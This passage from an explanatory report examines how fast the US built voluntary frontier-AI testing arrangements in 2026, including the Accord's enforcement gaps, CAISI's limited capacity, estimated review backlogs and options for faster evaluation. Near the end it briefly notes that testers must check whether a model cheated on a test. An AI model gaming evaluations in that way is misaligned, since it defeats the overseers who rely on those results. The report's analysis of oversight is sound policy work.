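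Companies have commercial reasons to keep their promises too. Business customers want products that will not break into other people's systems, and investors worry about lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A public commitment may also carry some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned could face such action.

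These incentives are weaker when safety slows a company down and its rivals do not wait. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The signatories and parts of the administration also disagree about how much the Accord settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as a start, while Basu reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, treated the work as finished.

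The harder objection to answer is that the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber and colleagues report that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. The Super Intelligence Force may now have that job, since it negotiated the December dates, but the only compliance review in those terms is by each company's own board.

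An official can do a basic check without understanding neural networks, by asking each of the six companies for its auditor's name, the contract that sets out the audit's scope, and the date of the board committee's meeting. If the answers were public, customers and Congress could check them too. But of the commitments due by 31 December, the companies have agreed to announce only the roadmap for internal controls, so a company could meet every deadline while keeping its auditor's name and findings private.

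## How fast the arrangements were built compared with the technology

The White House announced its finished testing framework 118 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did most to prompt it. That is quick for a government, but developers were releasing new models every few weeks, and CAISI's funding and NIST's main guidance on testing hardly changed in that time.

### The timeline in days

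| Date | Event | Days since the previous event | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | – | 0 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 | 56 |
| 3 August | The White House announces that the framework is complete | 62 | 118 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 57 | 175 |
| 3 December | The companies agree the Accord's first deadlines | 65 | 240 |
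| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards are due | 59 | 299 |

The White House said it finished the framework within the 60 days the order allowed. The deadline fell on Saturday 1 August, and the announcement came on Monday 3 August, 62 days after the order. The copy that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy is from 31 July, which supports the White House's statement.

Agencies had done worse with an earlier AI order. In December 2025 the president gave them three tasks concerning state AI laws and broadband funding, all due on 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that they had not completed or publicly announced any of them by 24 April. Mythos probably made the security framework more urgent.

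The dates show when officials finished documents, not whether they had a working system. On 3 August the White House did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

The clearest problem the delay has caused so far is that the government had to improvise two major decisions before the framework existed. In June it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, and it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

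### Why the orders and agreements came quickly

An executive order needs only the president's signature. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump approved the revised text on a Monday night, aides drafted the final wording the next morning, and he signed the order that day.

Getting officials to agree took longer. In early May, people involved in the talks told Axios that the White House and the companies could reach an agreement "within weeks at most". But the administration was split into three camps, according to anonymous sources in a Politico report cited in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. David Sacks favoured innovation, while Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wanted tighter restrictions. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff wanted companies to voluntarily give the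 government a first look at their models.

On 21 May the president dropped the first version, which "could have been a blocker" to American AI, and signed the second 12 days later. CIO Dive reported that the length of the review was the only significant difference between them. The dispute therefore delayed the signing by 12 days and cut the review period by two-thirds.

Making the system voluntary probably saved more time than that. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A mandatory review would have needed a firmer legal basis, probably from Congress, and companies could have challenged it in court. CAISI's agreements and the Accord were also quick because they needed only the parties' consent.

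The president's new AI task force also started quickly. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October, 11 days after Trump announced the group.

### Why money, staff and standards came slowly

Only Congress can provide new money. The order makes all the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies had to start with the money they already had. CAISI's allocation had still not risen by November.

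Hiring would have been slow even with more money. A specialist who applied on the day the president signed the order could still have been waiting for a security clearance when officials finished the work. The agencies therefore had to write the framework largely with people they already employed or could borrow.

The lack of a permanent CAISI director is harder to excuse, because the Commerce Department can choose one without waiting for Congress. The department has not explained the delay, but the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns in April, which suggests that the White House and the department may have had trouble agreeing on a candidate.

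There were other signs of tension over CAISI's role. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that in June a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about why the order gave CAISI no part in the testing. CIO Dive reported that NIST had taken down its May announcement of CAISI's new agreements without explaining why. A dispute over who should lead the testing would explain both, but neither proves there was one.

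NIST's guidance on benchmarks was still a draft more than 300 days after its release, and the comment period took up only 60 of those days. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on mandatory testing had made no visible progress more than 14 months after its introduction.

Some of these delays serve a purpose, though leaving the director's post empty does not. Outside experts can find mistakes during a comment period, and background checks keep some unsuitable people away from weapons secrets.

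### How fast the models changed

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, less time than the US government took for any one step in the table. The first, Gemini 4 Argon, was released on 30 September, initially only to selected users. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

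Google had not kept up that pace throughout the year. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) noted that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the smaller, cheaper Flash class in more than seven months. Google's chief executive had said that another large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June, but it had still not been released in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). A testing centre therefore has to handle quiet months followed by several important models at once.

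The British cyber ranges give a better idea of how fast hacking ability grew. The AI Security Institute reported the first completion of The Last Ones in mid-April and of the much harder Zero Energy on 1 December, 232 days later.

Those results raise doubts about how long the American benchmark will stay useful. The order gave the agencies 60 days to build it, whereas British specialists had needed five months for a single range. The agencies probably adapted tests they already had. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models available that summer, never beat Zero Energy, but its successor did. A test designed to distinguish between the models available in July could well have been too easy for November's.

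AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
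| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures do not mean that OpenAI's research was going twice as fast. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A project can still take as long as its slowest part, and OpenAI says humans remain central to the work (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But success on the longer tasks almost tripled in seven months, so a government that plans for the 2026 pace may be planning for too few releases.

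Testers can use agents too, if they can pay for them. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. CAISI can probably afford about $700,000 of computing a year, which would last one researcher about a month at that rate.

### How many models would be under review at once

The average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the length of each review (Little's law). At Google's pace of four models in 49 days, 30-day reviews would put about 2.4 models under review at once (4 ÷ 49 × 30). Five developers at that pace would have about 12 under review.

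This calculation assumes that every model counts as a covered frontier model and that the government uses the full 30 days each time. It also assumes that all five developers take part and sustain a pace that Google kept up for only seven weeks. The next table shows how much the answer changes under other assumptions.

| Releases by each of five developers | Share of models covered | Length of review | Under review at once |
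|---|---|---|---|
| Four in 49 days | All | 30 days | 12 |
| Four in 49 days | Half | 30 days | 6 |
| Four in 106 days, as with Google's Flash models | All | 30 days | 6 |
| Four in 106 days | Half | 30 days | 3 |
| Four in 49 days | All | 4 days | 2 |
| Four in 49 days | All | 90 days, as in the May draft | 37 |

Three to six reviews at once is more plausible than 12, because many releases are small or cheap models that would probably not qualify. Even three at once would mean about 34 reviews a year, and CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. The NSA and other agencies may do much of the work under the order, but their capacity is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government could keep up.

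A testing backlog would not necessarily delay releases, because the developer sets the release date and the 30 days can run out before the testers finish. The government would more likely test each model less thoroughly, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

### Ways to speed up testing

Officials could save the most work by giving a full review only to models much more capable than those they have already tested. Neon would probably not need one, because it scored only one point above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' general index.

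Argon would be a harder case because it scored 23 points above Google's previous model outside the Flash class but only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For national security, it is usually more useful to compare a new model with the best one already available, since an attacker can choose between companies. But the models' safeguards may differ, and a general score can fail to reflect a jump in hacking ability. Small improvements also add up, so officials should compare each new model with the last one they fully tested, even if several others came out in between.

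Automated tests could provide the quick check that such a rule needs. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median of $168 per run, and the institute completed them in four days. Running a good test therefore takes little time and money compared with the months of expert work needed to build one.

The main burden is replacing tests that have become too easy. Artificial Analysis dropped three benchmarks on which the best models had nearly perfect scores, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, had scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Automation also helps little with biology trials that involve human participants, and staff still have to check whether a model cheated.

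Testers could start earlier if developers gave them continuous access during training. They could examine saved versions of the unfinished model, prepare suitable tools, and use the last 30 days to check what had changed. The order permits this, although officials have reportedly asked for models close to launch. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that appear later, so testers would have to repeat much of the work. Developers would also have to expose valuable secrets for longer and assign staff to help.

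A standing team could begin as soon as a model arrived, which is how the British institute published results on Mythos Preview within a week. Congress would have to fund the team steadily, including through quiet months. It is still probably the best investment of the five, because the other four all need experienced staff.

The government will also need to update its threshold for hacking ability. The order tells the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can revise it without a new order. Frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan, and officials with a long queue might raise the threshold just to shorten the queue. The agencies could reduce that risk by defining the threshold as a fixed kind of damage, such as taking over a network with specified defences. They could then replace the test tasks every few months without changing what counts as dangerous.

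### The risk of keeping a bad test

Hasty work can also do lasting harm, because a test is expensive to change once agencies and companies have built their procedures around it. Officials may also keep a poor test because it lets them compare new models with old ones. Even Zero Energy contained a configuration error, and the American agencies had far less time to build their benchmark.

The Accord carries a similar risk. If Congress eventually turned the Accord's steps into law, the legislation could start from a weak standard that the companies wrote in 59 days.

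This is a strong argument against making early tests permanent, but a weaker one against using them. The government acted on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before it had a framework, and even a rough test with known limits would have given it more information. Agencies could adopt tests quickly but have each one expire after perhaps six months, and wait for an outside review before basing any legal duty on the results. The expiry date would force officials to reconsider a bad test, but they would need enough staff to have a better one ready by then.
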